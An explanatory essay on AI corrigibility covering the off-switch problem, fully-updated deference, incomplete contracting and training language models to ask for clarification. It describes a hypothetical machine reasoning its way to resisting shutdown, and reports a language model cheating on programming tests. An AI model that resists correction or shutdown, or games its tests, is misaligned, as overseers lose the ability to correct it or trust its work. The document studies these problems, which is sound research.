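*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with a machine that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers try to switch it off. The machine concludes that the answer is red paperclips or yellow staples, each with a probability of one half. Filling the world with an equal mixture of the two would score 50 out of 100 by its own measure. If people left to themselves would score 60, shutting down looks better than making the mixture.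 But the machine could score 100 by resisting shutdown and finding out which answer is right.

People want neither red paperclips nor yellow staples everywhere, but the machine's list of possibilities doesn't include that, so no amount of evidence can convince it of this. A clever enough machine would also foresee what it was going to learn, and so would have reason to resist from the beginning.

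Arbital considers making the machine's uncertainty about the true goal impossible to resolve, and finds that this also removes the machine's reason to defer to people. The machine should defer only if people's actions depend on the true goal, but in that case it can learn about the goal by watching them.

The off-switch paper had already acknowledged part of this. In its model, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. If the machine has other sources, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore makes deference depend on the machine's sources of information, a realistic level of uncertainty, and people whose interventions are reasonably rational.

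Resisting isn't always worthwhile for the machine. If failing would leave the office-supplies machine with nothing, it should resist only when its chance of success is above 60%. Arbital also allows that a slight difference between the machine's goal and ours might cause no conflict, for example if the machine has only a limited task or would lose more by fighting than it could gain.

The 2022 essay reports Russell's defense of the general approach against critics who had complained that a rule for learning preferences only moves the difficulty up a level, since someone has to write the rule correctly. Russell compares the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a method that provably works is real progress over trying to guess the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct rule for learning human preferences would almost certainly be much simpler than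 the preferences. But he argues that if the rule learns the wrong thing, being a learning rule doesn't make it any easier to switch off.

*Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the objection deserves less weight, but allows that the approach may have other problems that can't be solved. In a comment on the post, Christiano says that many researchers doubt anyone can write a learning procedure that gives the right answer even with unlimited data. They had hoped that a machine's willingness to accept correction would make such a procedure unnecessary, but he says that uncertainty alone doesn't remove the need for one.

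The objection is sound, but only against relying on uncertainty as a safeguard. A machine that had learned the right goal could stop deferring without doing much harm, but one whose hypotheses leave out the right goal stops deferring when people most need to stop it. The designer still gains something, because a list of hypotheses and a rule for learning from people may be much easier to get right than a full statement of what people want. The machine may also accept corrections for a long time before it has learned all it can.

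### Terms that nobody writes into a contract

People have long had to give incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a written reward with a contract. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every situation, and economists and lawyers have concluded that nobody can normally write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

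Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path after training, and because the reward doesn't cover vases, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract provides payment only for boxes would walk round it. The mover knows the contract has implied terms as well as written ones, and that breaking the vase could mean paying damages, losing future work or feeling ashamed. Where the implied terms are unclear, a court can settle them.

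Unlike a fixed penalty for side effects, custom adapts to circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment for treating injured people, nobody will mind a broken vase, unless perhaps it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict how a community would judge an action and that count a bad judgement against the action. They don't suggest writing the community's values into the machine, because they think that is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

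The economics of contracts also shows why it can be risky to reward only the measurable part of what is wanted. A school that pays teachers by test results may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to invent faults. In reward design, too, a weaker reward for the measurable part can sometimes give a better overall result. A cap on paperclips works in a similar way.

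The comparison explains well why an order for paperclips works between people, but it is less reassuring about machines. A machine that can predict how people would judge an action must also give that prediction weight when it chooses what to do. Courts and employers get people to do this by making a mover pay for the vase, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that such outside penalties seem difficult to transfer to AI. They look instead to something like guilt, a penalty that the machine assigns to any action it predicts people would disapprove of. The designer then has to train a predictor of disapproval, which a machine could exploit as it can any other reward model.

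### Teaching language models to ask

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* argues that an assistance game needs a machine with an explicit list of possible human goals, and that the usual way of training a language model has no natural place for such a list. Russell answered that this criticism applies only to systems built on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, and that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly.

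Developers can still train a model to behave as if it were uncertain. *The Veto Variable* describes Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training could plausibly make a model stably willing to accept correction. If so, the model would defer out of habit, and the habit might survive after the model had learned what people want. But like any other trained behaviour, it might not carry over to situations unlike the training.

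Developers can also give a model a convenient way to consult someone. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, this removed most of GPT-5's cheating on large programming tasks. The need to ask was easy to see in those tasks, because the tests visibly contradicted the specification. An order for paperclips contains no contradiction, so the model has to notice for itself that the quantity is missing and that a wrong guess would matter.

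Questions also take people's time. If the person loses one point for each question in the off-switch example, a machine that is 90% sure gains nothing by asking, even if the person always decides correctly. It can reasonably go ahead with one order of paperclips without asking. But an agent that makes a thousand such decisions during a long job, each with 99% confidence, should expect about ten of them to be wrong, and a person who had to approve all thousand would be doing much of the job themselves.
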